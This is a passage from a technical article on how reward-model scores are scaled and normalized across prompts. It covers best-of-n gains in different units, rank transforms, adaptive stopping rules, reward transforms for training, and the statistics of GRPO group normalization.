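in pooled standard deviations: e_n · E s · √(1 − S) / √(E s²)

in per-prompt standard deviations: e_n.

| Prompts (best-of-16) | Raw | Pooled units | Per-prompt units |
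|---|---|---|---|
| All with s = 1, S = 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| All with s = 1, S = 0.5 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| Half with s = 1 and half with s = 3, S = 0.5 | 3.53 | 1.12 | 1.77 |

Selection is identical in the first two rows. The gain in pooled units falls from 1.77 to 1.25 only because the prompts in the second row have different means. Adding a few prompts with unusual offsets to a test set would lower the gain further without changing which responses are selected. Pooled units are therefore a poor way to compare best-of-n results between reward models or datasets.

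In per-prompt units, the gain in the proxy's own score is e_n for every prompt with normal scores, so it doesn't measure the reward model's quality. If the measured gain is far from e_n, the scores are not normal. Per-prompt units are more useful for gold rewards, where the gain also depends on how well the proxy tracks quality.

Measuring gains in per-prompt units requires a good estimate of each prompt's scale s. For normal scores, dividing by a standard deviation estimated from only four responses, drawn separately from the n candidates, overstates the average gain by 38%, because the estimate is sometimes far too small. With 32 responses, the overstatement is about 2%. The candidates themselves should not be used for the estimate, because standardizing a small sample by its own standard deviation limits how high its best score can be.

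### How the choice of unit can reverse a conclusion

Suppose that the proxy and gold rewards for a prompt are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and that the gold reward has standard deviation s. A response whose proxy score is z standard deviations above the prompt's mean then has an expected gold reward ρ·s·z above the mean. The selected response has an average z of e_n, so

gold gain = ρ · s · e_n.

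Suppose two types of prompt are equally common. On type 1, gold rewards vary widely but the proxy is slightly misleading. On type 2, gold rewards vary less and the proxy is fairly good.

| | Gold standard deviation | Correlation | Raw gold gain, best-of-16 | Gain in per-prompt units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 3 | −0.2 | −1.06 | −0.35 |
| Type 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average | | | −0.09 | 0.26 |

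Best-of-16 lowers the average gold reward by 0.09 points, but raises it by 0.26 standard deviations when each prompt's gain is divided by that prompt's standard deviation before averaging. Every gain in the table is proportional to e_n, so the two averages have opposite signs at every n above 1. Pooled units would keep the sign of the raw average, because they divide it by a single positive constant.

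The raw average shows whether selection increases total quality when a point of gold reward is worth the same on every prompt. It is the right measure if gold rewards are, say, the cost of mistakes in dollars. The per-prompt average measures how far selection moves a typical prompt's answer within the range of answers the model usually gives. It is safer when the gold scores come from another Bradley-Terry model, whose scale may differ between prompts because of annotator noise. A standard deviation of 3 on type 1 might then mean only that annotators agreed more often on those prompts.

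A third measure, the win rate, is the probability that the selected response has a higher gold reward than a fresh random response to the same prompt. In this example it is about 40% on type 1 and 74% on type 2, for an average of 57%, which agrees with the per-prompt average. A developer who could tell the types apart would do better than either average suggests by using best-of-16 only on type 2, which would raise the raw average gold reward by 0.44.

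### Gao and colleagues' adjusted scores

In their overoptimization experiments, Gao and colleagues recentred each reward model's scores with one constant. They also rescaled each proxy's scores and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. They note that these adjustments do not affect best-of-n, and that they probably did not affect reinforcement learning either, because their training algorithm was insensitive to the scale of the loss.

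If the same prompts appear at every n, subtracting one constant, the average of the prompt means, removes prompt offsets from the average gain. Subtracting each prompt's own mean gives exactly the same average curve, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

Dividing the gold reward by a constant divides both α and β in R(d) = d(α − βd) by that constant. The paper mentions a single variance for the gold scores, presumably computed over the scores pooled from all prompts. If all prompts have the same scale, the coefficients in pooled units are √(1 − S) times those in per-prompt units. For a gold model with S between 0.34 and 0.65, the range that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found in other reward models, α and β would be between 59% and 81% of their per-prompt values.

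Comparisons between proxies within this study are unaffected, because they all used the same gold model. Applying the coefficients to another gold model or set of prompts requires knowing S. The location of the peak, d = α/(2β), transfers more safely, because any constant factor cancels from the ratio.

That holds only if every prompt's scores are divided by the same number. Suppose half the prompts have a gold scale of 3 and follow d(3 − 1.5d), and the other half have a scale of 1 and follow d(1 − 0.125d). At a given n, d is the same for every prompt, apart from small effects of repeated responses, so the average curve has the same form with averaged coefficients. The raw average is d(2 − 0.81d), which peaks at d = 1.23, or about 11 samples. Dividing each curve by its own scale before averaging gives d(1 − 0.31d), which peaks at d = 1.6, or about 34 samples, so the choice of unit would triple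 the recommended n.

Scale also matters for interpreting one of the study's less expected findings. Best-of-n raised the gold reward less for a policy with 6 billion parameters than for one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This would happen if the larger policy's responses varied less in quality, because a smaller scale lowers the curve without moving its peak. But a smaller scale would also shrink the gap between proxy and gold rewards, and Gao and colleagues found nearly the same gap for both policies. A difference in scale is therefore at most part of the explanation, and measuring the standard deviation of gold rewards within prompts would show how much it explains.

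### Ranks and what they discard

The rank transform replaces a score r with u = F(r), the fraction of the model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. For any continuous distribution of scores, u is uniform between 0 and 1. This is because, for any t between 0 and 1, u is below t exactly when r is below the t-quantile of the scores, which happens with probability t.

The rank of the best-of-n winner has density n·t^(n−1), as in the KL calculation, so its expected value is

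∫₀¹ t · n·t^(n−1) dt = n/(n + 1).

The winner's expected proxy rank is 0.941 for n = 16 and 0.999 for n = 1,000. A reward model that assigned scores at random would produce the same numbers, so plotting this rank against n only checks the code. The winner's gold rank is informative, and its average equals the winner's win rate against a random response.

Standardization keeps the shape of a distribution, but the rank transform erases it. The table compares three distributions of proxy scores.

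| Distribution of scores | Gain at n = 16, in standard deviations | Gain at n = 1,000, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.53 | 1.73 |
| Normal | 1.77 | 3.24 |
| Exponential | 2.38 | 6.49 |

The winner's expected rank is the same in every row. Going from 16 to 1,000 samples raises it by 0.058 in all three cases, although the winner's expected score rises by 0.2 standard deviations for the uniform distribution and 4.1 for the exponential. Ranks are therefore useful to someone who distrusts the size of score gaps, but they don't show whether extreme scores keep growing, which matters for predicting overoptimization.

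In practice the rank has to come from a finite set of K reference responses, so two candidates tie if no reference score lies between them. For the top two of n candidates, the probability of a tie is n/(n + K), because all orderings of the n + K scores are equally likely. With 16 candidates and 100 references, the top two tie on 14% of prompts. It is better to select by raw score and use ranks only for comparisons between prompts.

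### One raw threshold for many prompts

Best-of-n draws the same number of samples for every prompt, even if the first response is excellent. An adaptive rule samples one response at a time and stops when the best score so far is good enough, so it needs a definition of "good enough" that works for prompts with different score distributions.

With a fixed raw threshold, even moderate differences in offset greatly change how many responses a prompt needs. Suppose every prompt has normally distributed scores with s = 1, the prompt means also have a standard deviation of 1 (so S = 0.5), and sampling stops once a response scores at least 2. A prompt with a mean of 0 needs 44 responses on average, one with a mean of 1 needs 6, and one with a mean of −1 needs 741. If the offsets reflect real quality, the threshold applies one absolute standard to every prompt, which may be what a developer wants.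 If the offsets don't reflect quality, most of the computation goes to prompts that happen to have low offsets.

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) reject a fixed threshold in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* because the median score varied widely between prompts, even with the same language model and reward model. They scored 960 responses to each of 100 prompts.

Their starting point is a classic economic problem called Pandora's box, in which a person pays to open boxes one at a time and finally keeps the best prize. Each response is a box, and c is the cost of generating it. When the distribution of scores is known, the best rule is to stop once the highest score reaches a threshold τ that satisfies

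E[max(r − τ, 0)] = c.

At this threshold, one more response would improve on τ by exactly c on average. For a prompt with normal scores, τ equals the mean plus t standard deviations, where t depends only on c/s. The offset shifts the threshold and the scores equally, so it doesn't change the number of responses needed. A larger scale increases that number because there is more to gain from searching a wider distribution. With c = 0.01 points, a prompt with s = 1 needs about 38 responses on average, and one with s = 3 needs about 100.

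When the mean and standard deviation of the scores are unknown, Wan and colleagues' stopping method estimates them from the responses sampled so far, starting with at least three. It subtracts the estimated mean from the best score, divides by the estimated standard deviation s, and looks up the value of continuing in a precomputed table. Sampling continues while that value exceeds c/s, where c is the sampling cost. The stopping decision therefore still depends on the scale of the scores, even though the best score is standardized.

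A single very low score inflates the estimated scale and so leads this rule to sample more. Wan and colleagues therefore replace any score below the predicted 1st percentile with the current mean when they update their estimates. On mathematics problems with a limit of 32 responses, the method used an average of 15.8 responses for a small Llama model, 6.5 for a Qwen model and 5.0 for Grok-3-Mini. Accuracy was 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points lower than with best-of-32.

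### Preference probabilities as a common unit

Kalayci and colleagues replace the raw score with the probability that a user would accept the response. Their benchmark κ is the 99th percentile of the prompt's own score distribution, roughly what best-of-100 would reach. A response with score v has the acceptance rate

min(2e^v / (e^v + e^κ), 1).

The fraction e^v / (e^v + e^κ) is the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer the response to one at the benchmark. It is 0.5 when v = κ, so doubling it gives a response at the benchmark an acceptance rate of 1. A response 1 point below the benchmark has a rate of 0.54, and one 2 points below has 0.24.

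Adding an offset to all of a prompt's scores raises v and κ equally, so it doesn't affect the acceptance rate. The prompt's scale s does, because the formula uses the difference v − κ in points. If a prompt's scores are normally distributed with s = 0.2, the 99th percentile is only 0.47 points above the mean, and an average response has an acceptance rate of 0.77. With s = 3, the rate is 0.002. This is sensible if score gaps are log-odds of human preference, since people would barely notice the difference between responses to the prompt with s = 0.2.

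The percentile is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it during sampling. It takes the scores above the median, exponentiates them, and fits an exponential distribution to the results. It adds a safety margin for uncertainty, computes the stopping threshold from the fitted distribution, and stops if the best response exceeds it. In a simpler version, the user sets a target acceptance rate, and sampling stops when the best response reaches that rate.

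Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. They replayed the 960 stored scores for each combination in 100 random orders. For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, the simpler version used 15% to 35% fewer samples than best-of-n with the same average acceptance rate, and stricter targets gave larger savings. For most cost settings, the adaptive method found the higher score in more than 54% of comparisons when both methods averaged the same number of samples.

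The savings figure compares the adaptive method with best-of-n at the n that matched it on the same prompt. The savings therefore came from stopping after lucky early draws and continuing after unlucky ones, not from moving samples between easy and hard prompts. The reward model also served as the judge, so the experiment measured how many samples it takes to reach a high proxy score, not whether the responses were better.

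The method depends on scores being in Bradley-Terry units. Jacobson and colleagues found median within-prompt standard deviations between 0.63 and 0.97 for the two reward models in that experiment. For ArmoRM, which learned from ratings, the values were between 0.005 and 0.010. An average ArmoRM response would therefore lie about 0.02 points below the 99th percentile and have an acceptance rate of 0.99, so the simpler version would stop almost immediately on every prompt.

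The exponential fit also becomes less accurate, because it applies to e^r, not r. With 80 responses, using ArmoRM's raw scores made the error in the estimated rank of the best response more than 1.5 times as large. Jacobson and colleagues fixed this by dividing each reward model's scores by one constant, the median standard deviation within prompts. This makes reward models comparable but doesn't remove differences in scale between prompts.

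### Ranks in a latency-aware stopping rule

Sampling one response at a time saves computation but makes users wait. Jacobson and colleagues propose a rule that uses at most two batches. It generates the first batch in parallel, measures how long that took, and then decides whether to generate a second and how large to make it. A slow first batch suggests the server is busy and a second would be slow too.

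The rule has to weigh better responses against seconds of waiting, so it needs a unit of quality that means the same thing on every prompt. Jacobson and colleagues use the rank. They call the acceptance rate a heuristic and argue that ranks are more principled, because one set of trade-off parameters then works for any reward model. Uniform ranks also make the value of a second batch easy to calculate. If the best response so far has rank u, then N more responses raise the best rank by an average of

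N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1).

Twenty more responses add 0.153 on average if u = 0.80, but only 0.019 if u = 0.95. The rule calls for the second batch if this improvement exceeds the combined penalty for generating the responses and for the predicted delay.

The rule is hard to apply because u is unknown. The best of 16 responses always ranks first in its own batch, so the order of the scores doesn't show whether it was a lucky draw. The distances between the scores help, because a best response far above the rest probably has a very high overall rank. The rule therefore needs the tail of the raw scores to estimate u, even though u itself discards the tail. Jacobson and colleagues start from the exponential fit of Kalayci and colleagues and correct its errors with a regression trained on other prompts.

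They simulated the rule on 24 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset. With no penalty for waiting, it matched the average rank of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer responses. With the true ranks, it would have needed 25.0% fewer, so estimation error eliminated more than half of the possible reduction.

If the ranks were known, sampling one response at a time could save almost half the responses that best-of-n uses. Stopping at the first rank above 1 − p takes 1/p responses on average, and the response kept has an average rank of 1 − p/2. Best-of-n keeps a response with an average rank of n/(n + 1), so the average ranks are equal when 1/p = (n + 1)/2. For n = 40, this is an average of 20.5 responses, a saving of 48.75%.

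The advantage of measuring latency depended on the server. When waiting carried a high penalty and larger batches took proportionally longer, the rule reduced the combined penalty for responses and waiting by 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for a version that ignored the measured time. With the same waiting penalty but delays that did not depend on batch size, neither version reduced the total. All the delays were simulated, so these figures depend on the assumed server behavior.

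The next table compares the units by the average number of responses each rule would sample. It assumes that scores follow known normal distributions and that responses are sampled one at a time.

| Prompt | Raw score of 2 | Cost of 0.01 points per response | Acceptance rate of 0.75 | Rank of 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, s = 1 | 44 | 38 | 29 | 33 |
| Mean 1, s = 1 | 6 | 38 | 29 | 33 |
| Mean 0, s = 3 | 4 | 101 | 64 | 33 |
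| Mean 0, s = 0.2 | Practically never stops | 10 | 2 | 33 |

The drawback of ranks, shown in the last column, is that a prompt with nearly identical responses gets as many samples as one whose responses range from useless to excellent. If differences in scale are mostly an artifact of training, ranks are a reasonable way to avoid being misled by them. If the differences reflect real differences in quality, a rule that weighs computation against reward in points, or one based on acceptance rates, will use the same computation better. Jacobson and colleagues note that, for rewards that mark answers right or wrong, ranks optimize relative performance within each prompt, while the untransformed reward optimizes average accuracy.

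### Transformed scores as training targets

Changing the scores for a prompt without changing their order doesn't affect which response best-of-n picks, but it can affect training. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength γ maximizes the average reward minus γ times the KL divergence. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(u/γ), where u is the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A prompt offset cancels in the rescaling, but changing the size of the gaps between rewards changes the solution, even if the responses stay in the same order.

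Wang and colleagues argue that training on raw score gaps rewards the wrong improvements. Suppose one response beats a good reference 99% of the time and another does so 99.9% of the time. With γ = 1, training on raw scores favors the second response by an extra factor of 10, although people would hardly notice the difference. With the transform log σ(r − r_ref), the factor is 1.01.

For helpfulness, they set r_ref near the 85th percentile of the original model's scores on each prompt. To estimate this percentile, they scored 64 responses per prompt, trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of each prompt's scores, and assumed the scores were normally distributed. Training on the transformed reward gave higher win rates than training on the raw reward at every level of KL divergence, when measured with either a larger reward model or a language-model judge.

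Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from the cancellation. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward, possibly because of prompt offsets. The slope of log σ(z) is σ(−z), which is 0.007 at z = 5 and 0.993 at z = −5. A small difference in score would affect training nearly 150 times as much for a prompt whose scores happened to lie around −5 as for one whose scores lay around 5. Any nonlinear transform of Bradley-Terry scores therefore needs a reference point for each prompt.

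*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses ranks to train a model that will later run with best-of-n. The paper plots scores against ranks for ten random prompts, and the curves differ from prompt to prompt, so the same score gap can correspond to very different changes in rank. The method estimates ranks from 100 of the original model's responses to each prompt, transforms the ranks, and trains on the result with PPO. With 100 responses, an estimated rank near 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.024.

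The second transform depends on how people will use the model. With best-of-4, a response matters only if it beats three others, so training should concentrate on the top of the distribution. Balashankar and colleagues found that e^(10u) works almost as well as the best possible transform for n = 4. Under it, raising a response's rank u from 0.9 to 1.0 increases its reward about 150 times as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.5. The best-of-4 win rate over the original model was up to 3% higher for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summarization than with the best existing method.

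Ranks were a strong training reward even without the second transform. They gave about the same trade-off between win rate and KL divergence as GRPO, which standardizes scores within each group of responses during training.

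## How group normalization reshapes rewards in reinforcement learning

GRPO standardizes each reward using the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for a few responses sampled from the same prompt. This removes the prompt's offset and scale. But each reward is included in the mean and standard deviation used to normalize it, so an unusually high reward also increases the standard deviation it is divided by. In a small group, this caps normalized rewards and changes the shape of their distribution.

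### Removing the offset and the scale

Write each reward in a group as r_i = c + s·x_i, where c is the prompt offset, s is the prompt scale, and x_i is whatever remains. The group mean is c + s·x̄, so

r_i − mean = s(x_i − x̄).

Subtracting the group mean cancels the offset exactly, for any group size and any distribution of rewards. The group's standard deviation is s·std(x), so dividing by it also cancels the scale s and leaves (x_i − x̄)/std(x).

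The offset cancels only if all the rewards in the group share it. In multi-turn conversations, the rewards may not share an offset, because two conversations that begin identically can be in very different states by the fifth turn. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train language models for social dialogues such as negotiations. They show mathematically that a single group baseline adds variance to the training update whenever states at the same turn have different expected rewards, and they use PPO instead.

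Subtracting the mean can also change the training objective if a response's reward depends on the rest of its group, as with a bonus for differing from the other responses. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtraction leaves such a pairwise bonus with none of its proper weight in groups of two and three sevenths of it in groups of eight. A reward model normally scores each response separately, so its scores don't have this problem.

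Some implementations compute the standard deviation with the divisor G, and others use G − 1. The earlier example used G and gave advantages of −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. Using G − 1 changes them to −1.21, −0.17, 0.17 and 1.21. This multiplies every advantage by the same factor, √((G − 1)/G), so the choice hardly matters for training. The formulas below use G − 1 unless stated otherwise.

Implementations also add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This multiplies each advantage by σ/(σ + ε), where σ is the group's standard deviation. With ε = 0.0001, advantages are practically unchanged in a group with σ = 1 and shrink by 2% in one with σ = 0.005, at the low end of the ArmoRM scales mentioned earlier. They shrink more for prompts with nearly tied rewards, so the scale doesn't cancel completely for those prompts.

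### The largest possible normalized reward

Let z₁, …, z_G be the normalized rewards in one group. They sum to 0, and their squares sum to G − 1. Suppose the largest is z. The others must then sum to −z, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at z²/(G − 1). Therefore

z² + z²/(G − 1) ≤ G − 1, which gives z ≤ (G − 1)/√G.

The highest possible normalized reward is 1.5 in a group of 4, 2.47 in a group of 8, and 3.75 in a group of 16. A response reaches this maximum when all the others have the same reward, no matter how far its own reward is above theirs.

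Suppose seven responses have a reward of 0 and the eighth has a reward of 10. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 3.54, so the normalized rewards are 8.75/3.54 = 2.47 for the eighth response and −0.35 for each of the others. These values would be the same if the eighth response had a reward of 10,000 or 0.01, because the numerator and denominator would change by the same factor.

The limit therefore protects training from an extreme reward but also magnifies trivial differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which concerns recommender systems, points out that when one reward is a single step above seven equal ones, the advantages are the same as for one right answer among seven wrong ones. If the differences within a group are no larger than the noise in the rewards, the advantages are still around 1 in size, but chance determines their signs.

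Pearson and Chandra Sekar (1936), in *The Efficiency of Statistical Tools*, showed that a test for faulty measurements based on normalized deviations works well for one outlier but can miss two, because each inflates the standard deviation used to judge the other. The same effect limits rewards under group normalization. In a group of eight, two equally outstanding responses get normalized rewards of at most 1.62 each, and four get at most 0.94 each.

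An extreme reward can also make a good response score almost the same as the worst ones. Suppose the rewards are 10,000, 10 and six zeros. After normalization, the response with 10 gets −0.351 and each zero gets −0.354. Training therefore makes the response with 10 less likely, even though it would have been the best in its group without the extreme reward. This matters if the reward model sometimes gives a bad response an enormous score.

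### The exact distribution for normal rewards

If a prompt's rewards are normally distributed, the normalized reward of a randomly chosen response has a density proportional to

(1 − G z² / (G − 1)²)^((G − 4)/2)

between −(G − 1)/√G and (G − 1)/√G, for groups of three or more. W. R. Thompson published this distribution in 1935, and Pearson and Chandra Sekar restated it with the divisor G.

The formula can be explained geometrically by treating the G rewards as the coordinates of a point. Subtracting the mean puts the point in a space of G − 1 dimensions, and dividing by the standard deviation moves it to a sphere of fixed radius. The distribution of independent normal rewards is the same in every direction, so the point is equally likely to be anywhere on the sphere. A normalized reward is proportional to one coordinate of that point.

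With four responses, this is an ordinary sphere in three dimensions. Slices of equal thickness through such a sphere have equal surface area, which explains the flat histogram for four responses shown earlier. With two responses, the "sphere" is just two points, so the only possible values are −0.71 and 0.71 unless the rewards tie. With three, the density is highest at the edges. With five or more, it is highest in the middle, and it approaches the normal density as G grows.

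| Group size | Largest possible value | Shape | Share of values above 2 | Average value of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | Two points | 0 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.50 | Flat | 0 | 1.12 |
| 8 | 2.47 | Dome | 0.8% | 1.48 |
| 16 | 3.75 | Close to normal | 1.7% | 1.80 |
| 64 | 7.88 | Very close to normal | 2.1% | 2.35 |

For comparison, 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than 2 standard deviations above its mean.

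In statistics, a deviation divided by a standard deviation from the same sample is called an internally studentized residual. Pope's 1976 report for the US National Geodetic Survey, *The Statistics of Residuals and The Detection of Outliers*, contrasts this with external studentization, which takes the standard deviation from a separate sample. External studentization produces Student t distributions, which have no upper limit because the separate sample's standard deviation is sometimes very small. Internal studentization shortens the tails.

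Pope also gives a formula for converting a normalized reward to a t statistic, so ordinary t tables give the tail probabilities. Let v be a normalized reward divided by its largest possible value. Then v√(G − 2)/√(1 − v²) has a t distribution with G − 2 degrees of freedom. In groups of eight, a normalized reward of 2 gives v = 0.81 and t = 3.36 with 6 degrees of freedom, which gives the 0.8% in the table.

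These results suggest checking a training run with groups of eight by counting how many groups contain a normalized reward above 2.3. If the raw rewards are normally distributed, only about one group in 300 should. A much higher frequency means that many groups contain one response far ahead of the rest. Normalization removes the absolute size of these leads, so distinguishing a lead of 0.01 points from one of 10,000 requires the raw rewards.

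### The average advantage of a response

A response's advantage depends on the other responses in its group. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, average this advantage over all possible groups. The average measures how strongly training favors the response, so it acts as the reward that GRPO optimizes in place of the original one.

Without division by the standard deviation, a response's average advantage is (1 − 1/G) times the difference between its reward and the prompt's mean reward. This factor is the same for every prompt and response, so it acts like a slightly smaller learning rate.

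Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes a response's average advantage level off as its reward increases. The next table gives the approximate average advantage for a response whose reward is a given number of standard deviations above the prompt's mean, when the other responses' rewards are normally distributed.

| Distance above the prompt's mean | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | Very large G |
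|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 10 |

In groups of eight, improving a response from 4 to 10 standard deviations above the mean raises its average advantage by only 0.3. Modeling GRPO with standardized rewards and no limit on the advantage would greatly overstate the incentive to produce such a response.

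In groups of two, the higher reward always gets the same advantage, no matter how much higher it is. If the standard deviation is computed with divisor G, the two advantages are 1 and −1, and a response's average advantage is 2u − 1, where u is its rank under the rank transform. GRPO with groups of two therefore optimizes ranks. As groups grow, it gradually shifts to optimizing standardized scores.

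GRPO compares each response with others from the current model, whereas the rank-based training described earlier compared it with responses from the original model. A response that beat 90% of the alternatives at the start may beat only half of them later, which lowers its average advantage in groups of two from 0.8 to 0.

For finite groups larger than two, the average advantage generally has no simple formula, but it can be calculated numerically. Gao, Shi and colleagues tested such calculations on a 9-billion-parameter language model that answered four-option questions with a single letter, so they could read the probability of each answer directly. Their reward included a diversity bonus. With groups of four and eight, runs that divided by the standard deviation ended within 0.01 of the predicted probability for each option.

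### How far each prompt moves under a KL penalty

Removing differences in scale also changes how much each prompt influences training relative to the others. The effect is easiest to calculate for very large groups, whose mean and standard deviation match those of the prompt. If training maximizes the average reward minus b times the KL divergence from the original model, the best policy weights each response's original probability by e^(r/b), as with the transformed scores discussed earlier.

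If a prompt's rewards are normal with mean m and standard deviation s, this weighting produces another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of m + s²/b. The average of e^(r/b) under the original model is e^(m/b + s²/(2b²)), and the KL divergence is the new average of r/b minus the logarithm of that number:

KL = (m + s²/b)/b − m/b − s²/(2b²) = s²/(2b²).

Standardized rewards have s = 1, so the KL divergence becomes 1/(2b²) for every prompt. This assumes that the standard deviation used to divide the rewards stays at its starting value.

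Suppose two prompts have scales of 0.5 and 2, and b = 0.5. Without division, the trained model moves 0.5 nats from the original model on the first prompt and 8 nats on the second, while with division it moves 2 nats on both. Changing b can't remove the imbalance without division, because the model always moves 16 times as far on the prompt with four times the scale. The middle column of the table uses b = 0.73, which gives the same average KL divergence as the divided rewards.

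| | Unscaled, b = 0.5 | Unscaled, b = 0.73 | Scaled, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL for the prompt with s = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 2 |
| KL for the prompt with s = 2 | 8 | 3.76 | 2 |
| Average KL | 4.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Average gain in proxy reward, points | 4.25 | 2.92 | 2.5 |
| Average gain in per-prompt standard deviations | 2.5 | 1.72 | 2 |

At the same average KL divergence, training on unscaled rewards produces a larger gain in points, and training on scaled rewards a larger gain in per-prompt standard deviations. Best-of-n involves the same choice of unit, but in training the choice changes the model as well as the reported gain.

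Scaling rewards also makes reinforcement learning more like best-of-n, which moves the policy equally far on every prompt. A KL divergence of 2 nats corresponds to best-of-19. Without scaling, the policy moves about as far as it would under best-of-3 on one of the example's two prompts and best-of-8,100 on the other.

The imbalance remains in training runs that have no KL penalty. In an idealized run, each step multiplies a response's probability by e^(η·A), where η is a small step size and A is the advantage. If the step sizes add up to T, the KL divergence is T²s²/2 when the advantage isn't divided by s and T²/2 when it is, so the ratio between the two prompts is again 16 to 1 without division.

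Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that the best policy depends only on the ratio of the reward to the KL penalty weight b. Dividing a prompt's rewards by their scale s is therefore the same as using a penalty weight of b·s for that prompt. Group normalization thus keeps the policy closer to the original model on prompts with large scales and lets it move further on prompts with small scales.

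### Why the scale drifts during training

GRPO recalculates the standard deviation of the rewards at every step from the current model's responses, so it usually changes during training. It stays the same if the rewards are exactly normally distributed, because multiplying probabilities by e^(r/b) shifts a normal distribution without changing its width.

For other distributions, skewness determines whether the scale first grows or shrinks. As 1/b increases from zero, the mean reward initially rises at a rate equal to the variance, and the variance changes at a rate equal to the third central moment. The four prompts that Aouad and colleagues sampled heavily all had negative skewness, so by this formula their scales should shrink at first under this kind of training. Aouad and colleagues measured only the starting distributions, so they did not test this prediction.

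In the earlier example, half of a prompt's responses are good, the scores of the good and bad groups each have a standard deviation of 1, and the group averages are 3 points apart. The prompt's scale s is √(1 + 9 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 1.80. Once 95% of the responses are good, the scale is 1.19. With b = 0.5, the effective penalty weight b·s falls from 0.90 to 0.60. If few responses were good at the start, the scale and penalty weight would rise until half were good, then fall.

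Vojnovic and Yun describe a feedback loop in which rewards vary less as a policy concentrates on fewer responses, which weakens the effective penalty and lets the policy concentrate further. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzes the case where rewards are 1 or 0. If a fraction p of the responses is right, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)), so a right answer gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). These are 3 and −0.33 at p = 0.1, and 0.33 and −3 at p = 0.9.

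Mroueh's model assumes that each round of training finds the best policy for the advantages calculated at the start of that round. If p₀ is the original success rate and p is the rate after the previous round, the next rate is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · e^(−1/(b√(p(1 − p))))).

Suppose the original model is right 20% of the time. With b = 1, the first round raises its success rate to 75%. The standard deviation rises from 0.40 to 0.43, so the next round pushes slightly less hard, and the rate eventually settles at 68%. With b = 0.5, the first round raises the rate to 97%. The standard deviation drops to 0.16, and after the second round the rate is above 99.99%. If training had kept the original standard deviation, the rate would have stayed at 97%.

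With b = 1, the formula has another stable point close to 100%, so the final success rate can also depend on the path training takes. The model would approach this point if anything raised its success rate above about 93%. Mroueh proves that the success rate at any such stable point is higher than the original success rate, using a version of the formula that adds a small constant to the variance to keep it well behaved at 0 and 1. Real training takes gradient steps instead of finding the best policy in each round, but according to the paper, the success rate still stays near the stable point if the resulting errors are small enough.

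*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports that the mean and variance of rewards fluctuated strongly early in training, which made updates unstable. To fix this, the paper normalizes with a mean and standard deviation that are measured once and then frozen for each type of reward, such as a checklist or a reward model score, not for each prompt. Freezing a separate standard deviation for each prompt would make the KL calculation above more realistic, because the effective penalty weight would stay at b times the original scale.

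### The KL penalty in GRPO

The formulas s²/(2b²) and 1/(2b²) apply when the penalty is on the KL divergence of the new policy from the original policy. DeepSeek designed GRPO's penalty to estimate that divergence, but Vojnovic and Yun show that the penalty's gradient matches that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over responses from the original policy. This opposite divergence becomes very large if the new policy almost stops producing responses that the original often produced, but it only weakly penalizes the new policy for making some responses much more likely.

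For very large groups, they find that training can come to rest only when every response y satisfies

new probability of y × (1 − z/b) = original probability of y,

where z is the response's standardized reward under the new policy. The bracket must be positive, so no response can be b or more standard deviations above the new average. With b = 0.5, most of the probability has to be packed close to the highest reward, with a tail of worse responses below it. The previous calculation, by contrast, moved a normal distribution upward by 2 standard deviations and kept its shape. Normal rewards have no upper limit, so no policy can satisfy the new condition for them at all.

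The condition has an exact solution when there are only two possible answers. If the original model gives the better answer 20% of the time and b = 0.5, training raises this to 87% with very large groups and 65% with groups of two. Under the ordinary KL penalty the rate was above 99.99%, so a KL formula for one version of the penalty can be badly wrong for another.

The distinction fades when the penalty weight b is small. Vojnovic and Yun mention a default of b = 0.04 in TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face. At that weight, the probability of the better of two answers ends up at least 99.8% for very large groups and at least 96% for groups of two, as long as the original model sometimes gives that answer. The penalty then has little influence on the policy that training converges to, although a run may end long before it gets there.

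### Finite groups and the weight of hard prompts

Theoretical analyses of GRPO often assume groups large enough for the sample standard deviation to equal the true one. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) defends this assumption by showing that the sample standard deviation is only 3.5% too small on average in groups of 8 and 1.7% in groups of 16. But it also varies widely between groups. For normally distributed rewards, it typically differs from its average by about 26% of the true value in groups of 8 and 18% in groups of 16. The assumption is even less accurate for rewards of 1 and 0 when nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong.

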